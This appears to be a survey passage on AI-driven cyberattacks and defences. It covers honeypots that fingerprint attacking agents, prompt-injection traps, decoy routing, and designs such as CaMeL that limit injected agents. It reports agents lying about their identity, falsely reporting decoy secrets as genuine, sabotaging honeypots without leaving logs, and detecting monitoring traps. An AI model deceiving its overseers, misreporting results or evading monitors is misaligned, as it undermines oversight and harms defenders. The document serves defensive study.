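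There seems to be no public count of attacking AI agents for 2026 comparable to Palisade's. Some large figures cover activity directed at AI systems, whether people or AI agents carried it out. AWS recorded 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems in the first quarter and 6.2 million in the third. *OllamaDrama* (2026) counted 290,887 interactions with four decoy AI servers over 84 days, from 2,793 addresses.

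Counting AI agents by what visitors call themselves would be worse. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a script that stole 53 fake cloud credentials from honeypots over six days. In each run, the script rotated through between 43 and 473 false user agent strings, many of them the names of well-known AI crawlers. Anyone who trusted those names would have counted one script as many AI visitors.

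### Why hidden instructions work less well now

Palisade's first signal depends on the attacking agent falling for a prompt injection. Developers train models to resist injections to protect ordinary users, so this kind of detection becomes less reliable as that resistance improves.

In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr, tested whether a prompt injection could make attacking agents identify their model. They put the injection on a fake MCP server, using a published template of the same type that had worked best in Palisade's tests on GPT-4o. Five newer models, including Claude Opus 5, attacked the server in 30 runs, and none gave its real name.

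The agents sent messages to the reporting address 27 times, but these were empty or contained false names. An injection might therefore still reveal that a language model is present, but it also alerts the attacker to the trap. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent had seen a machine name containing "trap". In the remaining 21 runs with an injection, every agent recognised the injection during the attack, and 12 then called the server a honeypot or trap. Most kept attacking, but they told their operator, who could then avoid the server or feed it false information.

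A new, carefully tuned injection might work better than a published one. But the defender would have to keep replacing it as models improved, and each failure could expose the honeypot.

### Asking for information in return for a reward

*Say Shibboleth* instead proposes making the agent reveal something during its attack. The name comes from a biblical story in which guards identified enemies by their pronunciation of the word "shibboleth". In the computer version, a fake service holds something valuable, such as passwords, and releases it only after the visitor supplies certain information. The service never tells the agent to abandon its task, because supplying the information is part of the task.

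Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the visitor must supply an input a gate. A login form is a gate, and so is a box that asks for the reason for a change. Some gates separate agents much better than others, and the researchers express this as a gate's discriminative power, δ:

δ(g) = the average, over all pairs of different agents, of TV(P, Q)

P and Q are the probabilities with which two agents supply each possible input to gate *g*. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities. It is 0 if the two agents behave identically and 1 if their inputs never overlap.

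In an invented example, three agents meet a gate that asks for a username and another that asks for a short note.

| Agent | Username "admin" | Username "root" | Note opens with a ticket number | Note opens with a date | Note opens with a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

For usernames, the distance between A and B is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The other two pairs are 0.4 and 0.3 apart, so δ is about 0.27. For notes, the distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and δ is about 0.83. A defender should ask for a note, because if the visitor is equally likely to be A or B, the best guess is right 90% of the time from one note and 55% from one username.

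Nobody knows these probabilities for real agents, so the researchers estimated them by experiment. Claude Opus 5 designed a trap, several agents attacked it, and another model tried to tell the agents' records apart. The researchers also had the attacking agents interviewed about whether the trap had seemed real. Claude Opus 5 then used the results to revise the trap.

### Identifying the model

One finished honeypot is a fake MCP server that appears to hold access keys for electrical substations. To open a session, an agent must name the model it runs on, in a field that resembles a genuine MCP option. The server rejects placeholders and the names of retired models. It then requires an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback plan, and releases the fake keys after the agent submits the last of these.

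Many agents gave false names before the true one. In one session, Grok 4.6 sent 123 opening messages under 69 names and gave its own only once. Agents often used the names of old models, and 13 of the 15 tested models claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore listed the common false names and accepted the first valid name that wasn't on the list. This rule identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given.

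If the agent gave no usable name, a program examined its writing. It counted sequences of two to five characters, gave more weight to the distinctive ones, and compared the result with samples from each known model. Adding a new model required only a few sample attacks.

| Trap | Declared name alone | Writing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Fake office for approving changes | 90% | 54% | 92% |
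| Fake SSH server | 84% | Not used | Not used |

The 45% accuracy is well above the roughly 7% expected from random guessing among 15 models, but the overall accuracy of about 90% comes mostly from agents stating their own names. The combined method was just as accurate when tested on a harness or type of task left out of its training data.

The results cover few of the strongest commercial models because most refused to carry out the attacks. Claude Opus 5 took part through Anthropic's access programme. Accuracy ranged from 100% for Grok 4.6 to 79% for the Chinese model Hy3.

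### Identifying the harness

Writing style reveals little about the harness, so a separate trap tests for differences in how harnesses handle tools. Some harnesses hide passwords and keys in a tool's output before the model sees them, each by its own rules. The trap leaks three credentials in different formats, and the agent can use any one of them to continue.

| Leaked credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
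|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Token in two parts | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Token in three parts | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

An agent that logs in with the complete three-part token is therefore probably running in OpenCode or Claude Code. To narrow the choice, the trap delays one answer for 150 seconds and records whether the harness gives up, waits or lets the model do something else. It also checks whether several requests arrive at once or one after another. The model may cause some of this behaviour, for instance by setting its own time limit, so the program gives this evidence less weight.

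The honeypot identified the right harness in 92% of runs. The clearest evidence was enough to identify the harness in 44% of runs and was never wrong, while weaker evidence produced nearly all the other correct answers. There were six errors, which implies about 70 runs. Three of the errors came from short sessions that left too little evidence. Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, so the test can't fully separate the model's effects from the harness's.

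### When agents hide their identity

An attacker who knows about these traps can tell the agent to lie about which model it is. In a test of six models on the fake approval office, each agent was told to give the name of a real model outside the tested group, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it accepted any valid name.

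Identifying the model from its writing was much more accurate, at 81% without the instruction and 77% with it. The researchers suggest trusting a declared name only if writing samples for that model are available, and otherwise relying on the writing. This raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%.

That repair worked partly because the false names all belonged to models with no samples. An attacker could instead claim to be another model in the collection, and the rule would accept the claim. Always comparing the declared name with the writing, and reporting the identity as uncertain when they conflict, would be safer. The test was also fairly easy because the writing program already had examples of every model, harness and task involved. The agents gave false names but didn't try to change their style. An attacker could have a second model rewrite every message, and nobody has tested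 how much of the original style would remain.

### What an identification is worth

Knowing which model and harness an attacker uses helps defenders prepare. They can run the same combination against their own systems, check which of their defences stop it, and watch how its use changes over time. If a company hosts the model, a report with the exact times of the attack may help the company find and close the attacker's account.

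The first real deployment of Shibboleth traps was small, but it recorded an attacker that identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness, so a declared name can reveal tools the defender has never studied. But nobody can verify the name without the attacker's own files.

Identifying the model behind an attack doesn't identify the person using it, because thousands of people may run the same model and harness, including authorised testers and researchers studying the honeypot. Suppose two attacks have a 1% chance of coming from the same operator, and 20% of all attackers use the model and harness found in both. Even if each operator always uses the same tools, the match multiplies the odds by only 5, which raises the probability to about 5%. A rare combination would be stronger evidence, but an attacker could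 choose one to imitate somebody else. To connect an attack to a person, investigators need other evidence, such as payment records, reused servers or exposed files like those Unit 42 found.

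## Using decoys to protect real systems

Decoys can reveal what an attacking agent is, and they can also keep it away from real systems. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) notes that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended deception as a short-term defence against attackers with models as capable as Claude Mythos. OpenAI also recommended it at the Black Hat security conference in August. Thinkst sells decoys, so it has an interest in promoting them, but several research groups have measured how well they protect real systems.

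A defender can use deception in four ways.

| Use | What the defender does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Gives the agent useless work | Responders acting before the agent moves on |
| Distract | Offers a target that looks easier than the real one | The agent continuing to prefer the decoy |
| Disrupt | Plants text that makes the agent stop, refuse its task or run a harmful command | The agent's model believing or obeying the text |
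| Move | Sends the agent's requests to an isolated copy of the system | Software recognising the attacker in time |

Moving the attacker away from the real system is the only decoy method that cuts off its access. If a defender relies on delay, distraction or disruption, an agent that sees through the deception can go back to the real target.

### Early traps for AI attackers

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, which placed fake services with obvious flaws next to the real ones, such as a file server that let anyone in and a login page open to SQL injection. Mantis waited until an agent had exploited a decoy, then hid a prompt injection in the reply. Waiting helped because a visitor who exploits a flaw is probably malicious, and because the researchers found agents easier to steer once they had made some progress.

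The passive version of the injection trapped the agent in an endless series of pointless steps and fed it as much text as possible to raise the attacker's costs. The active version led the agent to run a command that gave the defender control of the attacker's machine. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time against agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) found in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* that defenders could often counter hostile agents without prompt injection. They developed 15 techniques in three groups. Cloaks make valuable material look unimportant, honey lures agents into revealing themselves, and traps lead them into loops or persuade them to give up. Many of the techniques rely on agents' habits. Models are trained on so many textbook attacks that they readily follow a lead that resembles one, and useless text can crowd important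 findings out of their limited memory. A defender can also try to trigger the model's safety training so that it refuses to continue the attack, much as the Hades malware may have done to defenders' scanners.

These defences protected all 11 machines in the main experiment. The machines came from hacking competitions and contained deliberate flaws. The researchers assumed that nobody would step in when an agent got stuck. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who runs hundreds of agents at once, but a person watching a single valuable target could quickly get an agent out of a loop.

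Text planted in advance has much less effect on newer models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) adapted 13 traps from this earlier work and tested them on 15 web applications with four attacking models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model got three attempts at each application. The agents broke in at least once in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application without any defence, and in the same number with all 13 traps in place. Eight traps had no visible effect, and each of the others made the agent take only one or two extra actions. The agents ignored claims unrelated to what they were investigating, and quickly checked and dismissed the rest.

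This wasn't a full test of Mantis, because the researchers planted its injection from the start instead of waiting for the agent to exploit a decoy. But the result agrees with the *Say Shibboleth* experiments, in which newer agents recognised a planted injection in every counted run.

### Striking back at the attacker's machine

In many countries, breaking into someone else's computer is a crime even if an attacker is using it. The Mantis researchers acknowledged these legal and ethical problems and tested their counterattack only on isolated machines. Mantis also strikes back without human approval, so if it mistook a harmless visitor for an attacker, the company running it could break into a stranger's computer within seconds.

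There are practical objections too. The attacker may be running the agent on another victim's compromised server, as the CyberStrikeAI attackers did with a server they used as a relay. The agent may also belong to an authorised tester. If it runs on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value, the defender takes a legal risk for very little gain.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) attempts a milder counterattack, which is to trick an attacking agent into revealing its API key, the secret code that lets the agent use its model and shows which account to charge. The researchers added a fake web address to an application and had a language model write its replies. If an agent kept probing the address, the replies hinted more strongly at a flaw and eventually claimed that access required an API key. A defender could report a captured key to the model's provider, which could then close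 the account. Using the key would raise much the same legal problems as breaking in.

The researchers tested eight hacking agents, each with two models, and captured a key in 9 of 48 runs. Two agents running on DeepSeek models accounted for all nine, giving up the key in all six runs with the weaker model and three of six with the stronger one. The Claude models identified the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, ran its tools in a sandbox that couldn't reach the key, so it couldn't give the key away even if its model was deceived. The trap is therefore unlikely to work against attackers who take the same basic precaution.

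### The Gingerbread House: moving an attacker to a copy

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a defence that sends attackers to a copy of the application they are attacking. It has five steps:

1. Before any attack, an AI agent reads the application's source code and settings, tries out a test copy, and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. Nobody tells it which flaw the application contains.
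2. Another agent uses the list to design lures, including fake pages, hints that lead to them, and honeytokens (fake credentials whose use reveals an attacker).
3. Software checks the plan. For example, no fake page may use an address that exists in the real application.
4. Once the application is running, a router decides where each request goes. If a visitor sends something that looks like an attack or asks for many missing pages, the router marks the visitor as a suspect but still passes the requests to the real application.
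5. If the visitor uses a honeytoken, opens a fake page or attacks one of the listed places, the router confirms the visitor as an attacker. It sends that request and all later ones to the copy, which has its own storage and a fake secret.

Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning, but the router follows fixed rules and uses no AI, so an attacker can't use prompt injection to change its decisions.

The researchers used CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web applications with real, critical flaws. They gave the attacker the application's address and eight possible goals, such as reading a secret file, but no description of the flaw. They also told it to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. The attacker in the first experiment was Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers had designed the deception with this model and these tasks in mind. They then tested ARTEX, the framework already involved in real intrusions, running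 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first against the same 40 applications and then against 20 new ones they had not used in the design.

| Attacker and tasks | Real break-ins, no defence | Real break-ins, lures and router | Real break-ins, expanded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 0 (39 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

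Seven of the nine missing ARTEX runs were disqualified for using a web tool, and the other two are missing because their applications failed to start or to accept the lures. There were no break-ins in the seven disqualified runs either. The effect is large, but zero break-ins in so few runs doesn't rule out occasional ones.

#### Why the exploits still worked

The researchers ran the same automatic grader on the copy and found that ARTEX had broken into it on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. Without a defence, ARTEX had succeeded on 20 and 15 of these tasks, and the differences between the two sets of results could be chance. Many of ARTEX's exploits had therefore worked, but on a system that held nothing of value. If the lures had protected the application by confusing ARTEX or wasting its time, the exploits should have failed on the copy too.

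The flaw therefore remains in the real application, and anyone whose requests reach that application can still exploit the flaw. A break-in on the copy does help the defender, because the recorded requests show which flaw to fix.

ARTEX also misled its own operator. In 30 of the 110 valid runs with either version of the defence, it reported a planted secret as genuine, and in 20 of those it had no working exploit. Five of its reports labelled one item a decoy or trap but presented another planted value as genuine. One of these dismissed a leaked administrator password as a decoy because the login had failed, but listed a planted key from the same file as real. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so other attackers may be much harder to mislead.

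#### What it cost and what live AI added

Planning took 7 to 16 minutes and typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application. The defender also has to run a second, isolated copy of the application.

The expanded version called Claude Opus 4.8 up to three times during each attack to place new lures on the copy. This typically cost another $1.80 to $1.90 per attack and brought no clear benefit. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the attacker, break-ins fell from five to one, but that could be chance, and the expanded version also had stricter rules for confirming attackers. The model placing the lures starts work only after the router has moved the attacker, so it can do very little to protect the real system, though it might keep the attacker busy or feed it more false information. ARTEX reported planted secrets on 17 of 51 comparable tasks with the expanded version and 10 with the basic one, which could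 also be chance. A defender with limited money should start with the prepared lures.

#### Weak points

The real application is exposed until the router confirms the attacker. With the basic version, confirmation typically took six requests on the original tasks and five on the new ones, or less than half a minute. Only 22 of the planner's 39 plans listed the part of the application that contained the flaw. When a plan missed that part, the defence worked because ARTEX tried many other things first and set off a different alarm. In one case, ARTEX opened a fake page only after sending more than 31,000 requests to an address that didn't exist.

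An attacker who already knows the flaw doesn't need to explore. For the easy tasks in the new set, the researchers' exploits took only two or three requests. If the planner had missed such a flaw, the attack could be over before the router had confirmed anyone as an attacker.

Changing identity is probably an even better way around the defence. In the experiments, each attacker had a private entrance to the application, so the router never had to work out which requests came from the same attacker. On the internet, an attacker who switches network addresses would look like a new visitor, and ARTEX's users already vary their addresses. The copy could even help attackers because it has the same flaw as the real application. An attacker could develop an exploit on the copy, return from a new address and use it on the real system in a few requests. Roh and colleagues name identity changes as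 a weakness but didn't test them.

The router also never sends a confirmed visitor back to the real site. A customer confirmed by mistake would keep using a fake site, and their orders and messages would never reach the real one. In 117 runs, the router never confirmed a harmless program that followed links through the application, but unlike real customers, that program didn't log in, search or upload anything.

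Finally, the experiments don't show that moving attackers to decoys is better than blocking them, and nobody has compared the two. A firewall that refused every request from a confirmed attacker might have protected the real applications just as well. A good argument for moving attackers is that blocking signals that something has gone wrong, so a blocked attacker may return under a new identity sooner.

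### Decoys beside a reachable target

AgentSnare leaves the real application open to the attacking agent and tries to lure it to a more attractive decoy. Hints on the website point to a fake maintenance server. When the agent looks at a part of the server that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents it, for example by writing a settings file that names a database. A conventional program checks that the new material fits what the agent has already seen, records it, and answers later commands from that record. The agent can therefore read the same file twice, or follow a password from one file to another, without finding a contradiction.

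The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. For each step, a larger model proposed three versions of the next decoy, and a simulated attacker reacted to each. The version most likely to keep the attacker exploring became a training example.

With AgentSnare in place, the agents did not break into a real application in any of the 60 combinations, compared with 29 combinations without a defence. The Cowrie honeypot, offered to the agents through the same hints, left 19 combinations open to attack, and a model-driven honeypot called HoneyLLMd left 13. AgentSnare absorbed only about half of the agents' actions, so they had many chances to attack the real application. They often stopped before breaking in because they treated the task as already complete. Of their 724 claims to have completed the task, 648 rested on evidence from the decoy.

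Each run had a limit of 200 tool calls. A more patient attacker might discover that the stolen data was worthless and go back to the real application, which would still have the flaw.

Keeping the fake server consistent seems to matter more than using a powerful model. In a smaller test on the 15 applications, the attacker broke into six when they had no defence. It broke into four when a commercial model, GPT-6 Luna, made up each reply as it went along, but only one when the same model worked with the record-keeping program. It broke into none when the complete AgentSnare system was used. With numbers this small, chance could explain some of the differences.

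AgentTrap was much less effective at keeping attackers away. Agents broke into the real target in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without a defence and in 38 of 48 (79.2%) with AgentTrap. Most of the drop, five of eight runs, came from two agents running on the weaker DeepSeek model. Agents running on Claude models broke in almost as often with AgentTrap (16 of 18 runs) as without it (17 of 18).

The results of AgentSnare and AgentTrap differ partly because their real targets were not equally difficult. AgentTrap's real application had one flaw that the agents nearly always found, while AgentSnare's attackers failed in about half of the combinations even without a defence. A decoy is less likely to distract an agent when the real target is easy, because the agent may succeed before it investigates the decoy.

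| System | What keeps the attacker off the real target | Most obvious way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Gingerbread House | A router sends its requests elsewhere | Return under a new identity |
| AgentSnare | A decoy keeps offering new leads | Check whether the stolen data is genuine, then go back |
| AgentTrap | Replies suggest an easier way in | Attack the real address anyway |

A defender could combine the first two approaches. A convincing decoy like AgentSnare's would attract the agent. The agent's first command there would confirm that it is an attacker, and a router could then block its path to the real application. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

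### Attackers who look for decoys

Most of these experiments used attackers who had no training or instructions for spotting particular decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gave an attacking agent this knowledge and tested it with three open models on networks containing Cowrie and two honeypots that imitate industrial equipment. Two versions of the agent used the same tools, but one saw only the raw results of its probes, while the other was also told which results were typical of known honeypots.

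The informed agent correctly identified 979 of 1,008 honeypots (97%), compared with 189 (19%) for the uninformed agent. The difference was greatest for the industrial honeypots, where identification rose from 11% to 97%. The evidence was almost always available to both agents, but the uninformed one usually failed to see what it meant. The informed agent also mistook a real server for a honeypot less often, in 1 of 142 cases compared with 7 of 142.

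This result shows how easily an attacker can defeat a well-known decoy with its usual settings, since researchers have published ways to recognise all three honeypots. It doesn't show that the agent would recognise a decoy built for one company. The informed agent also received a rule for deciding what counted as a honeypot, so the 97% partly measures how well it applied that rule. The only real service in the test was a remote login server, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would mistake real industrial equipment for a decoy.

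In a small test, the agent Rouxii, running on GPT-5.4, broke into three of 15 applications when they had no defence and none when AgentSnare protected them. This is weak evidence that AgentSnare works, because there were only three break-ins to prevent. Of Rouxii's success claims, 77.6% rested on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary GPT-5.4 agent, so Rouxii was probably more careful about which evidence it accepted.

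An attacker that recognizes a decoy can also sabotage it. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws that let an attacker disable one of the industrial honeypots without leaving a record in its log, and make the other give false information to later visitors. When given the option to sabotage a honeypot it had identified, the informed agent chose to in 655 of 663 cases. A defender who relies on a honeypot for warnings should therefore check that it still answers properly, since a lack of warnings may mean that someone has disabled it.

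An attacker may skip decoys to save money. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, gave an agent a fixed budget for model use and had it attack a network of 20 machines, eight of them honeypots. The agent screened each machine before attacking it and ranked the rest by how genuine they looked, how serious their flaws were and how much it had already spent on them. After breaking in, it checked again and left if the machine looked fake.

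The first check rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the 12 genuine machines. The second reduced the average cost of entering a honeypot from $0.50 to about $0.04. With a budget of $5, the agent broke into an average of 3.66 genuine machines, compared with 3.00 when it divided the money equally and 2.33 when it chose targets at random. The agent could break into only four of the 12, so this was close to the maximum. With $1, the strategy made no difference to the number of break-ins.

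These averages come from only three runs for each budget. The second check was perfect largely because the researchers had given the honeypots and the genuine machines different network restrictions, which the check could detect. Many companies restrict their real servers in the same way as these honeypots, and the agent might have abandoned those servers as fakes.

### When suspicion protects real systems

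If an attacker avoids everything that looks like a decoy, a company could protect a real server by making it look like one, or by announcing that some of its systems are traps. The attacker would then have to choose between wasting effort on decoys and passing over real targets.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional attackers in which those merely told that deception might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't identify the decoys. The security company Tracebit repeated the study with AI attackers and found that the same warning sharply reduced their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7.

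Other results suggest that suspicion may not change what an agent does. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) compared nearly 11,000 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human attackers and concluded that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on humans. Roh and colleagues cite the underlying research as finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. In that research, models were asked what they would attack but couldn't carry out the attack, which may be why its results differ from Tracebit's.

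The *Rouxii* experiments come closer to measuring avoidance. The researchers asked the agent for its next step, then told it that honeypots were present and asked again. The informed agent switched to avoiding 40.1% of the targets it had first planned to attack, compared with 23.0% for the uninformed one. But these figures combine real services with honeypots, so they don't show whether the warning protected real services. Avoiding a honeypot protects nothing and saves the attacker trouble. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the first check rejected no genuine machines, but nobody had tried to make those machines look fake.

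None of these studies disguised real systems as decoys and counted how many the agents left alone. Such a test would also need to include agents that don't know the signs of a honeypot. Many decoys attract attackers by looking easy to break into, so these agents might attack the disguised systems first.

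## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Better models, filters and instructions to be sceptical make a defensive agent harder to deceive, but attackers keep finding text that deceives it. Engineers can also build the agent so that a successful deception does little damage. To do this, they assume that hostile content will sometimes control everything the model writes, then work out what the harness would let the model do in that case.

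### The dangerous combination

An agent can do serious harm if it reads untrusted text, has access to secrets or important systems, and can act or send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the version that leads to data theft, in which an attacker plants an instruction to fetch private data and send it to an outside address, and the agent is able to obey. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft. Outgoing channels are easy to overlook, though, because the web address of an image the agent loads or a link it shows someone can contain stolen data.

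Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to agents that change things, for example by deleting a file or editing a setting. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, or can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

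A defensive agent usually has to read untrusted text, so its designers mostly choose between the other two.

| What the designers remove | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets and systems | A file inspector on a disposable machine | It clears a malicious file |
| The power to act or send data out | A triage agent that searches internal logs and only advises an analyst | It gives the analyst a false account |
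| Untrusted text | An agent that applies approved firewall changes and never reads logs | It applies a bad change that someone approved |

An agent can also switch between these arrangements during a session. A threat intelligence agent could read articles on the open internet, then permanently lose its connection before it searches the company's logs. It couldn't send the results to an attacker, but a false article it had read could still mislead the search.

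Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. A triage agent could therefore still report that a real attack is harmless.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, recommends that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger who emails a company has no right to edit its firewall, so an agent shouldn't have that right while it reads the stranger's email.

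### Separating reading from acting

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) proposed that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. All six make the agent less flexible.

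One design gives each untrusted document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only fixed values. If staff report 500 suspicious emails, a separate model reads each one and must answer "fraudulent", "harmless" or "unsure", and the harness rejects any other answer. An injection can make a model misjudge the email that contains it, but can't change the other 499 verdicts or forward anyone's messages. The design loses detail, since a new kind of fraud may not fit any of the permitted answers.

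In another design, a model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the list contains one call that reads the calendar and one that emails the manager. Hostile text in a calendar entry could change the body of the email but couldn't add a recipient or another call. This design works less well when the permitted tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant allowed only to find and move files could still move secret files to a public folder.

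### CaMeL: a planner that never sees the raw text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines a planner, a reader and a record of where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes how these parts fit together. Suppose an analyst asks the agent to email an incident report to the contact named in a support ticket.

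1. The planner, a model that sees only the analyst's request, writes a short program that reads the ticket, extracts the contact's address and sends the report.
2. A conventional program called the interpreter runs the planner's program.
3. The interpreter passes the ticket to a second model, which has no tools and returns the address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records its origin and the limits on its use. The planner never sees the ticket or the address.
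5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy, which might forbid sending internal reports to an address taken from text that outsiders can edit.

An injection in the ticket could change the address but couldn't add a step to the program. The policy check would stop the email if the address came from a forbidden source.

The steps of an investigation often depend on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes loops and alternative branches before any model sees the screen, so hostile content may influence which branch runs but can't create a new one.

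### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, which combines everyday tasks for agents with tools and injections that try to disrupt them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's published result as 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens.

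Later tests found a larger loss of usefulness. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, injections got through. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. RANDORI, a newer system, did much better in the same comparison, with nearly perfect security and about the usefulness of an unprotected agent. The loss is therefore not inherent in the approach, but a company can't assume that its own policies will reduce usefulness by only the seven percentage points in the original result.

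Overly rigid policies are one cause of the loss. If an analyst asks an agent to block the addresses in a partner's report, a system that never lets outside text fill in a tool call would refuse, because the addresses have to come from the report. *ROPE* (2026) reports that one such system, PFI, completed two-thirds fewer tasks than the unprotected agent on a harder test, AgentDyn. ROPE instead uses the user's request to decide what to trust for each value in a tool call. The partner's report could then determine the addresses but not how long the block lasts or which firewall it affects.

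Small models lose a larger share of their useful work to this protection because they complete fewer tasks to begin with. *CapLite* (2026) tested eight models with a program that checks the values in each tool call. Removing that program and its filter on values let 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) succeed and raised the share of harmless tasks completed by 5.6 percentage points. The full system completed only 25.6% of harmless tasks, so the checks blocked a noticeable amount of useful work.

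All the systems that rely on labels can fail if the first label is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems generally trust whatever the user types. If an analyst pasted a suspicious email into a request, the system would trust the attacker's words as if the analyst had written them. The deployed version of another system, FIDES, treats data without a label as trusted. A SOC should treat unlabeled data as untrusted and give analysts a separate place to submit suspicious material.

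### Least privilege, isolation and reversible actions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how exact those permissions must be. They ran two small open models on 13 tasks with harmless versions of tools for sending email, editing settings and controlling equipment. Each model faced 156 attacks under each defence. The table separates attacks in which the model proposed the attacker's action from those in which the action took effect.

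| Defence | Smaller model: proposed | Smaller model: carried out | Larger model: proposed | Larger model: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Strict checks on the values in each call | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the user's request | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Marked text and an attack detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

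Listing the allowed tools did little, because an attacker who chooses the recipient can do a lot with an email tool. Tying permissions to the request worked much better, even though the models still proposed most of the attackers' actions. It didn't reduce the number of harmless tasks completed, and the smaller model finished more of them, 71% instead of 50%, because the checks blocked its own mistakes.

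The detector did best on the larger model, but the attacks were written in advance and didn't adapt to the detector. Combining it with request-based permissions stopped every attack on both models, though the smaller model then completed only 44% of harmless tasks. A SOC has good reason to use both defenses if its model can still do its normal work with them on.

Isolation limits what the agent's machine can reach. It would have kept the malicious program in Friendly Fire away from the researchers' computers. But an isolated agent can still misuse any channel its task requires. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injection can make it send sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message.

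Designers can also have agents take actions that someone can undo. An agent can quarantine an email instead of deleting it, suspend an account instead of removing it, or block an address for an hour instead of permanently. But undoing an action doesn't always undo the harm. If an agent disconnects a hospital's medication system, reconnecting it an hour later won't help a patient who missed an urgent dose.

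### Redesigning an agent that changes firewall rules

Suppose a company's agent investigates requests that its web firewall blocked. The agent reads the whole log record and can add or remove any firewall rule. An attacker sends a request whose user agent string claims that it came from the company's own security scanner and that the firewall needs an exception. If the agent believes this, it opens the firewall to the attacker. GhostJacking exploited the same combination of reading logs and changing settings.

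A safer version would work as follows:

1. Conventional software splits the record. It sends the time, the matched rule and the source address of the network connection to a decision program. A reader model receives the text that the visitor wrote.
2. The reader has no tools. It returns an attack type from a list of eight and a confidence of low, medium or high. The software rejects anything else.
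3. The decision program combines this answer with facts from the company's own systems, such as how many requests from that address the firewall blocked in the past hour.
4. The program chooses from a short menu: do nothing, block the source address for an hour, or open a ticket for a person. The menu contains no way to remove a rule or create an exception.
5. A separate check refuses to block essential addresses, such as the company's offices and payment provider, and allows no more than 20 temporary blocks in any hour.
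6. If a rule needs loosening, a person files the change in the company's approval system. Another program confirms that the approval is current and matches the exact change before applying it. This program never reads the log.

The last step follows the approval check that Shayoni and colleagues tested on network agents. When the check rejected a change, it substituted a safe step, such as fetching more logs, so the agent could continue investigating. The agent's final action was useful in 99% of the attack scenarios.

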